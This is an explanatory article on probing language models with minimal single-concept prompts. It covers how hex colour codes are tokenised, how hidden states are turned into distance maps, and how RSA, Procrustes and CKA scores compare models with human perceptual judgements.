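# Minimal Concept Prompts as Probes of What Language Models Know

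## What it means to probe a model with a single concept

A minimal concept prompt is a short text that presents a language model with one concept and almost nothing else. Researchers use such prompts to study how models organise concepts, for example whether a model places crimson closer to orange than to green, or fear closer to tension than to contentment. They examine the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt, or the text it produces in reply. They usually then compare the result with what people report about the same colours, tastes or feelings.

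*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) uses two prompts that each present a single concept. One reads "The description of the color given as #HEXCODE", where a colour code such as #9B081A, a dark red, replaces the last word. The other reads "Describe the person who is feeling", followed by an emotion word such as "afraid". The colour prompt is meant to test whether a model trained only on text arranges colours roughly as people see them, with neighbouring hues close together and the whole set in a ring. The emotion prompt is meant to test whether the model sorts feelings along the lines that psychologists find in human ratings, chiefly how pleasant a feeling is and how much agitation goes with it. The model receives one colour or emotion at a time and isn't asked to compare them; the researcher makes the comparisons afterwards.

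### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-token input after which a model should put the highest probability on "Berlin", a much smaller one on "Bonn" and a smaller one still on "Paris". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it.

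Between input and output lies a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. The list as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

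where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term reworks each token's list on its own. After the last layer the model rescales the final hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A single prompt produces a hidden state for each token at each layer. Singh and Chopra use the hidden states of the last token because only that token can draw on the entire prompt. Their template for musical pitch, for example, always ends in the unit Hz, so any difference between the final token's hidden states for 261.63 Hz and 554.37 Hz must come from the earlier tokens, through attention.

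### The parts of a probe

Every probe of this kind has a stimulus, a template, a readout and a reference for comparison. The stimulus is the item that changes from prompt to prompt and stands for the concept: #9B081A, "afraid", "quinine". The template is the fixed wording around it. The wording has to stay fixed, since otherwise a difference between two hidden states might come from the wording and not from the colours. (Singh and Chopra print their colour template in three slightly different forms, with "given as" in two places and "given by" in another, so a reader cannot be sure which one they ran.)

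The readout is what the researcher takes from the model as evidence. It can be a hidden state at a chosen token and layer, an answer in words, or the probability of an answer. Singh and Chopra used four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. They took the last token's hidden state at every layer and used these states to make a map of the stimuli for each layer.

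A map needs a baseline, because any set of number lists has some pattern of distances. Singh and Chopra compared theirs with human similarity data for colour, pitch and taste. For emotion, they used a database of English words that people had rated for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. They add that a match shows a similar organisation but should not count as evidence of human-like perception.

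The word "probe" also has a narrower meaning in machine learning. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes running a model, collecting its hidden states, and training a second, usually small, model to predict some property from them. If the second model succeeds, the hidden states carry information about the property. When Singh and Chopra state that their approach involves no probing, they mean this narrower sense, since they train nothing. "Trained classifier" is the clearer term for it.

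### From similarity judgements to hidden states

Psychologists had the same problem long before language models existed, because they could not look inside a person to see how that person represents red. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trace one way around this to Roger Shepard's work from the 1960s onwards. The experimenter shows people pairs of colours and asks how similar the two are, deliberately leaving "similar" undefined. A method called multidimensional scaling then uses the average rating for each pair to place the colours on a map, where colours rated more similar are closer together. The resulting map is the familiar colour wheel.

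Amos Tversky objected in 1977 that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances obey. The distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, and a detour through C is never shorter than the direct route. The objection applies to hidden states too. Singh and Chopra measure how far apart two hidden states are by the angle between them, which is the same in both directions, so their maps could not show an asymmetry even if people's judgements had one.

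In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same question psychologists had put to people, for pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and the timbre of instruments. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. They introduce the work with a thought experiment in which explorers reach a planet whose inhabitants are long gone and find only a huge archive of text. The experiment asks how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the explorers could reconstruct from it. A model trained on human text allows a similar test for human perception, and its ratings give a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains.

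Their prompt was far from minimal. It had a sentence about the dataset, a sentence explaining the task and its scale from 0 to 1, three example pairs with human ratings, and then the pair to rate. They could not have read hidden states instead, because the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not let outsiders see them. Ku and colleagues compare this to the position of psychologists before modern neuroscience. Open-weight models do not have this restriction. Singh and Chopra used the human data that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled for colour, pitch and taste, but left the rating question out of their prompts. Rating every pair of fourteen colours takes 91 requests, while fourteen prompts supply all the hidden states needed to compare the same pairs.

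### Why so few words

Short prompts are also economical, but Singh and Chopra say they kept theirs short to avoid adding meaning or task-specific reasoning that does not belong to the stimulus. The last token's hidden state depends on every token before it, so each extra word can affect it. If the template called #9B081A "a warm, festive color" and the hidden state resembled those of other warm colours, the experimenter might credit the model with knowledge that the prompt had supplied.

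The worry has some experimental support. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) placed a short cue about seeing or hearing before captions given to Qwen3-32B. When the model went on to generate text, the cue to see moved its representations closer to those of an image model and further from those of an audio model, and the cue to hear did the reverse. When the representation came from a single pass with no generation, which is closer to what Singh and Chopra do, adding a cue lowered the agreement between models.

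However, a prompt with little context leaves the model to guess the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that this uncertainty causes much of models' sensitivity to wording. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models can often fill in requirements that a prompt leaves out, but do so inconsistently.

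Even a minimal prompt supplies context. Singh and Chopra's template for taste is "The description of taste on tongue given by", and without those words the model might as easily associate "MSG" with food labels or chemistry. The template has to pick out one aspect of the stimulus. It is reasonable to hope that the hidden state then reflects mainly the model's own encoding of the stimulus, but Singh and Chopra did not test this against longer prompts, and they list other prompting conditions among the topics that still need study.

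### Three senses of "the model knows"

Suppose the colour map comes out as a ring. Saying that the model knows how colours relate could then mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the information is *recoverable* from hidden states, that it is *expressed* in answers, or that it is *used*, meaning that it affects what the model does.

Recoverability is the weakest evidence of what a model knows. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out that if every prompt has its own distinct hidden state, anything that can be extracted from the prompt can also be extracted from the hidden state. A colour code already spells out its amounts of red, green and blue, so a sufficiently powerful classifier would almost certainly find them. It would be informative to find information that can be read with little or no extra processing, such as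 plain distances between hidden states that already match human judgements.

What a model expresses about a concept is whatever appears in its output. When Singh and Chopra let three models continue the prompt for #9B081A, the continuations included "maroon" and the correct percentages "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue". They also gave the colour's lightness as 12.7%, where the usual formula gives about 32%, so an answer can express some of what the code contains and get the rest wrong.

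Information can often be recovered from a model's internal layers even when its answer is missing or wrong. Pecher and colleagues had LLaMA-3.1-8B judge whether short texts were positive or negative. Its free-text replies scored 4% on average without an instruction in the prompt and 73% with one. Much of the shortfall without an instruction arose because the model kept writing about the film under review and never produced a label. Classifiers trained on its middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a classifier recovered the right value from the final layer in 74% of the trials in which the model gave a wrong one.

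Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a way to put both kinds of knowledge on one scale. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let some method $S$ score each answer. Knowledge is then the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the method ranks the right way round:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

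If Paris scores above London and Madrid but below Lyon as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", $K$ is two thirds. $K$ measures external knowledge when $S$ may use only the model's token probabilities, and internal knowledge when $S$ may use its hidden states. Over about 1,700 factual questions and three models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

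Gaps like these need careful interpretation, because the classifier is trained on the task and the model is not. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), a classifier trained on labelled data used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to label queries by the capabilities they require, while the model itself was given four examples in its prompt. Only the classifier got all three labels right on 29.6% of queries, and only the model did on 3.6%.

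There is also a halfway house between hidden state and answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) states the relation as

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

where $Z$ is the right answer, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ here the model's scores for the candidate answers, $\hat{Z}$ the top-scoring candidate, and $H$ the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once one has seen the item after the bar. Each step towards the answer can lose information and none can add any. A model might pick the same option every time while the score of the other option settles the right answer exactly. Anyone who looked only at its choices would conclude that it knew nothing.

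None of this shows that the model uses the information. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding argues that a hidden state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong about the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying BERT misidentified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation works only if some internal state represents parts of speech, affects the classification, and was wrong in this case. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar conditions on information and use but drops the one on error.

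The direct test of whether a model uses the structure in its hidden states is to change those states and see whether its behaviour changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They derived a pattern of numbers for each of 171 emotion words, then added some of these patterns to the hidden states of activities the model had to choose between. The "blissful" pattern raised an activity's preference score by 212 points on average and the "hostile" one lowered it by 303, on a scale where formatting data into tables scored 1374. However, those patterns came from paragraph-long stories rather than minimal prompts. Singh and Chopra altered no hidden states and call their analysis primarily descriptive. Their maps are therefore evidence that human-like structure can be recovered, but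 they don't show whether the models use it.

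## How a colour code carries a concept into the model

A hex code describes a colour on a screen by its amounts of red, green and blue light. Each amount is a whole number from 0 to 255, written with two digits. Two are enough because the notation counts in sixteens and uses the letters A to F for ten to fifteen. A pair with the digits $a$ and $b$ has the value $16a + b$, which gives for #9B081A

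$$\text{9B} = 16 \times 9 + 11 = 155, \qquad \text{08} = 8, \qquad \text{1A} = 16 \times 1 + 10 = 26.$$

Dividing by 255 turns these into about 61% red, 3% green and 10% blue. Red dominates but is well short of its maximum, so the colour is a dark red. Designers often restate such a colour as hue, saturation and lightness (HSL). HSL lightness is the midpoint between the largest and smallest channels, here 81.5 out of 255, or 32%. Hue is an angle on a colour circle with pure red at 0°, and this red is at 353°. Its saturation is 90%.

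The completions that Singh and Chopra print for this code include a hue and a saturation, along with the correct channel shares and the mistaken lightness of 12.7%. The hue, 0°, is only seven degrees off around the colour circle. The saturation, 94.7%, is almost the same as the 94.8% that HSV, a related system with a different formula, gives. The lightness doesn't fit CIELAB either, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. CIELAB also puts the lightness of #9B081A at about 32 out of 100.

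The other two codes with printed completions gave similar results. For #73B7C3, the phrases include the accurate descriptions "cool light blue" and "slight green undertone", but also a lightness of 84.3%, when the HSL value is 61%. For #AAC901, they include "yellow-green", with 67.8% red and 81.2% green against true values of 67% and 79%. The verbal descriptions are more accurate than the numbers, and the least accurate number is lightness, which requires finding the largest and smallest channels and averaging them. This evidence is limited, though, because it covers only three codes, and Singh and Chopra pool selected phrases from three models without indicating which model produced which.

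### From six digits to a handful of tokens

Tokenisers don't split a hex code by colour channel. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation of a tokenising library, lists the same splitting pattern for Llama 3 as for cl100k, the tokeniser of GPT-4, and for Qwen2 a pattern that differs only in taking one digit at a time. The cl100k pattern separates letters from digits and cuts runs of digits into groups of up to three from the left, as *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes. *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, a tutorial, shows that the newer Qwen3.5 still breaks numbers into single digits. Applied to four hex codes, these rules give the following pieces:

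| Hex code | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| #9B081A | # / 9 / B / 081 / A | # / 9 / B / 0 / 8 / 1 / A |
| #AAC901 | # / AAC / 901 | # / AAC / 9 / 0 / 1 |
| #7F7F7F | # / 7 / F / 7 / F / 7 / F | # / 7 / F / 7 / F / 7 / F |
| #808080 | # / 808 / 080 | # / 8 / 0 / 8 / 0 / 8 / 0 |

A run of letters such as AAC may split further, depending on which letter combinations the tokeniser learned. When Llama 3 tokenises #9B081A, the token "081" holds both digits of green and the first digit of blue, while the two digits of red are in separate tokens. The boundaries vary between codes because they depend on where the letters fall. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Gemma, the third model family in Singh and Chopra's study, also uses one token per digit.

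No single token therefore contains the colour. To get from #9B081A to dark red, a model has to recognise the characters as a colour code, work out which digits belong to which channel, weight the first digit of each pair sixteen times as heavily as the second, and judge the three amounts together. It could take a shortcut and use only the first digits, 9, 0 and 1. These fix each channel to within 15 steps out of 255, which is enough to tell a dark red from a light blue. It could also have memorised common codes such as #FF0000, but most of the 16.7 million codes must be rare in any training text.

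Single-digit tokens may make the job easier. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, models did arithmetic better with single-digit tokens than with larger chunks. It is an open question whether that advantage carries over to base sixteen.

The split also affects the readout, because Singh and Chopra's colour template ends with the colour code, unlike the pitch template. For #9B081A the last token is "A", the second digit of blue, which can shift the blue channel by at most 15 steps and contains no information about red. Before the first layer, any two codes that end in the same token have the same last-token state, however different their colours.

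Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found that reading only the last token was unreliable even for colour names. Compared with averaging over all tokens, it reduced the best agreement with CIELAB to about a sixth in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but increased it somewhat in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that position and prompt format influence representations at the end of a sequence too strongly.

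### Similar spelling and similar colour

The greys #7F7F7F and #808080 differ by one step in each channel. They are about 0.4 units apart in CIELAB, and Loyola and colleagues put the smallest difference people notice at about 2.3. But the two codes have no digit in common at any position, and Llama 3 splits them into different numbers of tokens. #FF0000 and #0F0000 differ in only one digit, but the first is bright red and the second is almost black.

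If a model organised hex codes purely as strings of characters, its distances between them could still correlate with human colour judgements, because codes with the same first digit in every pair stand for similar colours. A researcher who found this correlation might wrongly conclude that the model had colour knowledge.

Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for colour codes. The best measurements are for ordinary numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar two numbers are. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model rated every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, a million ratings per model, and the researchers averaged the two orders.

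They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The string distance, known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The numerical distance reflects the fact that people tell small numbers apart more easily than large ones:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

For positive numbers, the numerical distance is one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. So 199 and 200 are three edits apart but have a numerical distance of 0.005, while 100 and 200 are one edit apart and have a numerical distance of 0.5. The original adds a tiny constant to each number so that zero has a logarithm.

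One version of the prompt gave the bare numbers, and the other two wrapped them in int() or str(), programming notation for treating a value as a whole number or as text. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each distance explains, averaged over the six models.

| Numbers presented as | Both distances together | Numerical distance alone | String distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
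| plain | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The two distances overlap, so their separate shares don't add up to the joint one. A better measure of the spelling effect is how much string distance adds to a prediction that already includes numerical distance. It adds 12 percentage points for plain numbers, 8 with int() and 21 with str(). Context changes the relative influence of the two distances, but spelling still has an effect even when the numbers are explicitly labelled as integers.

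These averages combine models that differ widely. For plain numbers, numerical distance alone explained about 78% of the larger Llama's ratings and string distance 11%, compared with 43% and 36% for GPT-4o. The researchers also tested three of the models on numbers written in base 4 and base 8. In base 4, string distance explained more than numerical distance for both GPT-4o (43% against 30%) and the larger Llama (37% against 34%). That is a bad sign for hex codes, which also use an unusual base. However, the researchers did not test base 16, and models may handle it better than base 4 because programmers use it constantly.

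Marjieh and colleagues say they chose the range 0 to 999 because each of these numbers is a single token in the models they used. This is right for Llama 3.1, but *Tokenization counts* lists Mistral's tokeniser as splitting numbers into digits, so Mixtral is probably an exception. Where each number is a single token, the result is more striking, because the tokens for 331 and 231 have no visible parts in common and the model must have learned from its training text that they are spelled alike. A hex code is split into several tokens, and similar codes often share some of them, so the overlap in spelling is directly available to the model.

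The mixture also appears in hidden states. Marjieh and colleagues trained two classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at the last token of the rating prompt, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict string distance. The numerical classifier's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with string distance, although the two distances correlate at only 0.27. The string classifier's output correlated at 0.65 with string distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

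Spelling also affected choices. In one task, the model had to pick which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Over thousands of such three-digit problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose the more similarly spelled but more distant number 37% of the time, and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did, at 0.02% and 0.41%. Spelling can evidently have a strong influence on a model's similarity ratings even when the model decides correctly. Llama-3.1-8B is more relevant here because Singh and Chopra's models have roughly three to eight billion parameters.

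A colour study could control for spelling without any new data from the model. The researcher would compute the string distance between every pair of codes, check how well it predicts the human judgements, and measure how much of the agreement between model and people remains after subtracting its contribution. Singh and Chopra report no such check. They find that the colour ring is clearest in intermediate layers, but this doesn't show whether the ring reflects spelling or colour. The last token's hidden state can't reflect either property of the whole code until attention has brought in information from the earlier digits.

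### Recognising a colour code without reading it

Even a component that responds specifically to hex codes might not represent colour. Researchers can break hidden states down into thousands of "features", patterns that are inactive on most inputs, and have another language model label each one from the texts that activate it. Neuronpedia, a public website, collects these features and their labels. One entry, for layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, has the label "hexadecimal numbers and colors". Its longer description mentions both colour codes and the 0x notation that programmers use for memory addresses and other numbers.

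If the label is right, the feature would be active for both #9B081A and #73B7C3, and for many strings that don't represent a colour. It would push the hidden states of all hex codes in a common direction, making them more similar, but it could not place red closer to orange than to other colours. A classifier could distinguish colour codes from other text using such a feature alone.

The labels may not be accurate. Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B "hexadecimal color codes", yet that feature is active on 4.35% of tokens in a sample of general text, far more than colour codes could account for. The feature in the larger model is active on 0.04%. Neither entry includes example texts to check the label against, so the entries illustrate the distinction but don't prove anything about how Gemma handles colour.

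Little research covers how language models decode hex codes, and no published study appears to trace the process layer by layer. The closest work concerns image generators, which first use a language model, called a text encoder, to turn the prompt into lists of numbers. In *NumColor*, Butt, Hernández and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of five text encoders with the CIELAB colour space. The outputs for colour names kept much of that space's structure, while those for hex codes and RGB values lost about 60% of it. Given numerical colour prompts, the image generator FLUX produced the right one of 13 broad colour categories only 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing.

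Butt and colleagues blame the splitting of codes into meaningless fragments and the rarity of codes in image captions. Splitting can't be the full explanation. They report that the encoder T5 splits #FF0000 into #, FF, 00 and 00, which follows the channels exactly, and the models in Singh and Chopra's study produced sensible colour descriptions from much less convenient splits. Butt and colleagues replaced the fragments with a single trained list of numbers for each colour, which raised FLUX's accuracy to 55.7%. But this both changed the tokenisation and supplied colour knowledge, so it does not show which of the two had been the problem.

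### Codes, triples and names

A hex code is one of several ways to present the same red, and each way leaves the model a different amount of work.

| Stimulus | What the wording already states | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| #9B081A | the three channels, in base sixteen and run together | grouping the digits, converting them, mixing the channels |
| rgb(155, 8, 26) | the three channels, in ordinary numbers | mixing the channels |
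| hsl(353, 90%, 32%) | hue, saturation and lightness | which colour lies at 353°, and that 353° is close to 0° |
| dark red | the colour category and its darkness | the exact shade |
| maroon | no colour term or number | the meaning of the word |

RGB triples avoid the awkward splits, at least in Llama 3, where 155, 8 and 26 are one token each. The spelling problem remains, since 155 and 255 differ by only one digit. The best-known control for memorisation also uses RGB triples. As *Representation in large language models* recounts, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model RGB triples paired with colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name triples from another part. In a second condition they rotated the pairings, so that every pair was wrong but the relations among colours stayed intact. The right name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time in both conditions,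 which memorised pairs cannot explain. Their prompts contained worked examples, though, so they weren't minimal.

HSL triples would make a poor test of whether a model knows the colour wheel, because the first number is the hue's position on the wheel. A model that only placed nearby numbers near each other would put most of the hues in order. It would need to know something about colour only where the scale wraps from 360 back to 0, since 353 and 3 are far apart as numbers but are both red.

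Colour names need no arithmetic, but they have a similar spelling problem, because "dark green" and "light green" share a word that already names their category. Loyola and colleagues compared English descriptions that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", with descriptions that don't, such as "dull teal". The first group matched CIELAB about four times as well at its best layer. In all five models, that layer was either the input or the first layer after it, where averaging over tokens amounts to averaging the stored entries for the words. Part of the match may therefore come from shared words.

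Some colour names also evoke the objects they come from. Butt and colleagues left "salmon", "tomato" and "chocolate" out of the vocabulary from which they built their colour codes, because the words' association with food could affect the images. In a minimal prompt, "salmon" might likewise end up near "tuna" because both are fish. *ColorGPT* (2025), a system that recommends colours for designs, uses a word followed by its hex code in brackets. This format is practical for a designer, but a researcher who used it as a stimulus could not tell whether the model had relied on the word or the code.

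Codes and names go wrong in different ways, so a study that used both for the same colours would be more convincing than one that used only codes or only names. #9B081A and "maroon" look nothing alike but mean roughly the same colour, while swapping the last two digits of the code gives #9B08A1, a purple. The study could compare the distances among the model's representations of the codes with the distances among its representations of the names. Checking whether #9B081A lies closer to "maroon" or to #9B08A1 would not be enough, because features for the code format would bring all the codes closer together. If both sets of distances put the reds near the oranges and far from the greens, neither shared digits nor shared words would be a likely explanation.

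## From a prompt to a map of concepts

To compare codes with names, or a model with people, a researcher has to turn a set of prompts into a table of distances. Singh and Chopra's procedure is typical. Researchers mainly disagree about which token to read and which layer to report, but choices at earlier and later steps can also change the result.

### Stimuli and their human baseline

The human data usually determine which stimuli a study can use, because the comparison needs a human judgement for every pair. For colour, Singh and Chopra use a classic set of 14 colours with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres, which Marjieh and colleagues converted to hex codes with a script. Ordinary screens can't show a pure wavelength exactly, so each hex code stands for a slightly different colour from the one people judged. The pitch data cover 25 tones over two octaves, each about 6% higher in frequency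 than the last.

The taste data cover ten flavours, but nobody rated how similar they were. Instead, the data record how often people mistook one flavour for another, and Marjieh and colleagues convert these confusions into similarities:

$$s_{xy} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}}$$

where $p_{xy}$ is the share of tastings of $x$ that people identified as $y$. If people recognise each of two flavours 80% of the time and take it for the other 20% of the time, the similarity is 0.25. The formula gives one number for both directions, even if people often mistake acid for quinine and rarely do the reverse.

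### From hidden states to distances

The researcher inserts each stimulus into the template and runs the model once per prompt. The model generates no text at this stage, so there is no random sampling and a second run should give the same numbers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each prompt yields 33 hidden states for its last token, one from each layer plus the input to the first layer, so 14 colours yield 33 sets of 14 points. The later steps treat each set separately.

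Singh and Chopra measure how far apart stimuli $i$ and $j$ are by cosine distance:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two hidden states number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the states' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 for two states that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. It ignores length so that differences in scale between layers don't affect it.

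Singh and Chopra also use cosine distance for the human ratings of pleasantness, arousal and dominance in their emotion baseline. Because cosine distance ignores length, it can make very different ratings look identical. If they used the raw ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, a word rated 2 on all three and a word rated 8 on all three would point in the same direction and have a distance of 0. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale first would prevent this, but they don't mention doing so.

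On the model's side, the hidden states of a layer usually have a large component in common. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) notes that two random states from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5, and a fixed template probably makes them more alike still. Write each state as $h_i = m + u_i$, where $m$ is the common part and $u_i$ is specific to the stimulus. If $m$ is much longer than the specific parts and at right angles to them, then

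$$d_{ij} \approx \frac{\|u_i - u_j\|^2}{2\,\|m\|^2}.$$

The large denominator compresses all the distances into a narrow range near zero without changing their order. The square in the numerator causes a bigger problem. Suppose three hidden states lie in one plane at 0°, 30° and 60°. Each neighbouring pair is 0.13 apart and the outer pair is 0.50 apart, so the route through the middle state is much shorter than the direct one. Cosine distance therefore violates the triangle inequality, as Tversky found human similarity judgements do, and no map can reproduce such distances exactly. Subtracting the layer's average hidden state removes most of $m$, but it can also change the order of the distances.

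### Drawing the map

Multidimensional scaling looks for positions $y_i$ on a flat map that make the following sum, called the stress, as small as possible:

$$\text{stress} = \sum_{i<j} \left(d_{ij} - \|y_i - y_j\|\right)^2$$

Each term in the sum is the squared difference between a pair's dissimilarity and its distance on the map. A program starts from some arrangement and moves the points until no small move lowers the sum. The orientation of the resulting map is arbitrary, and so is whether it is mirrored. Singh and Chopra cite Joseph Kruskal's 1964 paper, whose method fits only the order of the dissimilarities, but the formula they print fits the values themselves. Their maps are therefore subject to the distortion from squaring.

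A flat map can also suggest structure that the data lack. For example, four items that are all 1 unit apart fit together as the corners of a triangular pyramid, but no flat map can keep all those distances equal. The flat layout with the lowest stress (0.17) is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21. It looks like a small colour wheel, although the items are all equally far apart in the data. A ring is therefore weak evidence that a model has a colour wheel, and the order of the hues around the ring is much better evidence.

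### Scoring the match with people

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the full dissimilarity matrices without using the maps. *Representational geometry*, a paper on comparing brains with computer models, explains that this avoids having to work out which unit of one system corresponds to which unit of the other. None of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state has a counterpart in a human rating, but a distance between red and orange can be obtained from both a model and a group of people.

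Singh and Chopra rank all the pairs in each matrix and compute the Spearman correlation between the ranks. For $P$ pairs without ties, where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k \delta_k^2}{P(P^2-1)}.$$

Here is an invented example with four colours and so six pairs:

| Pair | People | Rank | Model | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
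| red–orange | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| green–blue | 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 | −1 |
| orange–green | 0.6 | 3 | 0.09 | 2 | 1 |
| red–blue | 0.7 | 4 | 0.12 | 5 | −1 |
| red–green | 0.8 | 5 | 0.11 | 4 | 1 |
| orange–blue | 0.9 | 6 | 0.13 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.89$. The model's distances span only 0.08 and people's span 0.7, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the order of the distances. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the values themselves and gives 0.94 here, though it too is unaffected by their overall size. Neither number shows where the errors are. In a set of 14 colours, each colour appears in only 13 of the 91 pairs, so the score can be high even when one colour is badly out of place.

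Procrustes alignment compares the two maps instead. It turns or flips the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one:

$$\text{residual} = \min_{R} \|Y_{\text{model}}R - Y_{\text{human}}\|_F^2$$

Each $Y$ is a table of map coordinates, $R$ is a rotation or reflection, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Singh and Chopra report $1 - \text{residual}/2$. Halving the residual makes sense if they first centred both maps and scaled each so that its squared coordinates add up to 1, because the residual then lies between 0 and 2. With that scaling, the score does not depend on the maps' position, size or orientation, or on any information lost when the distances were turned into map coordinates.

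Its weakness is that some rotation will always produce some agreement. By a rough calculation, two unrelated flat maps would score about 0.3 on average with 14 stimuli and nearly 0.4 with ten. RSA has no such offset, because its average over all possible shuffles of the labels is exactly zero. RSA is therefore safer to rely on when the two scores disagree, as they do for Singh and Chopra's ten flavours.

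Loyola and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts by converting distances into similarities:

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They set $\sigma$, which controls how fast similarity falls with distance, from the median distance. They do this for the model and for CIELAB, which gives two similarity tables, $K$ and $L$. They then centre each table so that every row and column averages zero, and compute

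$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\|\bar K\|_F\,\|\bar L\|_F}$$

where the bars over $K$ and $L$ mark the centred tables. CKA ignores rotation and, because $\sigma$ adapts to the data, overall scale. Unlike RSA it uses the values, and it therefore depends on $\sigma$. Loyola and colleagues did not try other settings, and they read their scores as comparisons between layers, not as absolute measures.

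The score also has a chance level above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for CKA this level rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of stimuli. For example, a model that placed all 14 colours at the same distance from each other would have no colour structure, but its CKA with a perfect ring of colours would still be $\sqrt{2/13} = 0.39$, using plain dot products as the ring's similarities. With 1,000 colours it would be 0.04. Gröger and colleagues studied real models with up to eight dimensions per stimulus, whereas 14 colours in Llama-3-8B have nearly 300, so uncorrected CKA is a poor choice for sets this small.

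### Which token to read

The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, but the model also uses it to predict the next word. By the final layer, this state has to separate prompts with different continuations, but it doesn't need to separate prompts with similar ones. For example, "afraid" often precedes "of" and "satisfied" often precedes "with", so a late hidden state could group emotion words by the preposition they take. If the same punctuation mark is likely to follow every hex code, the last layers may place the colours close together even when they look very different.

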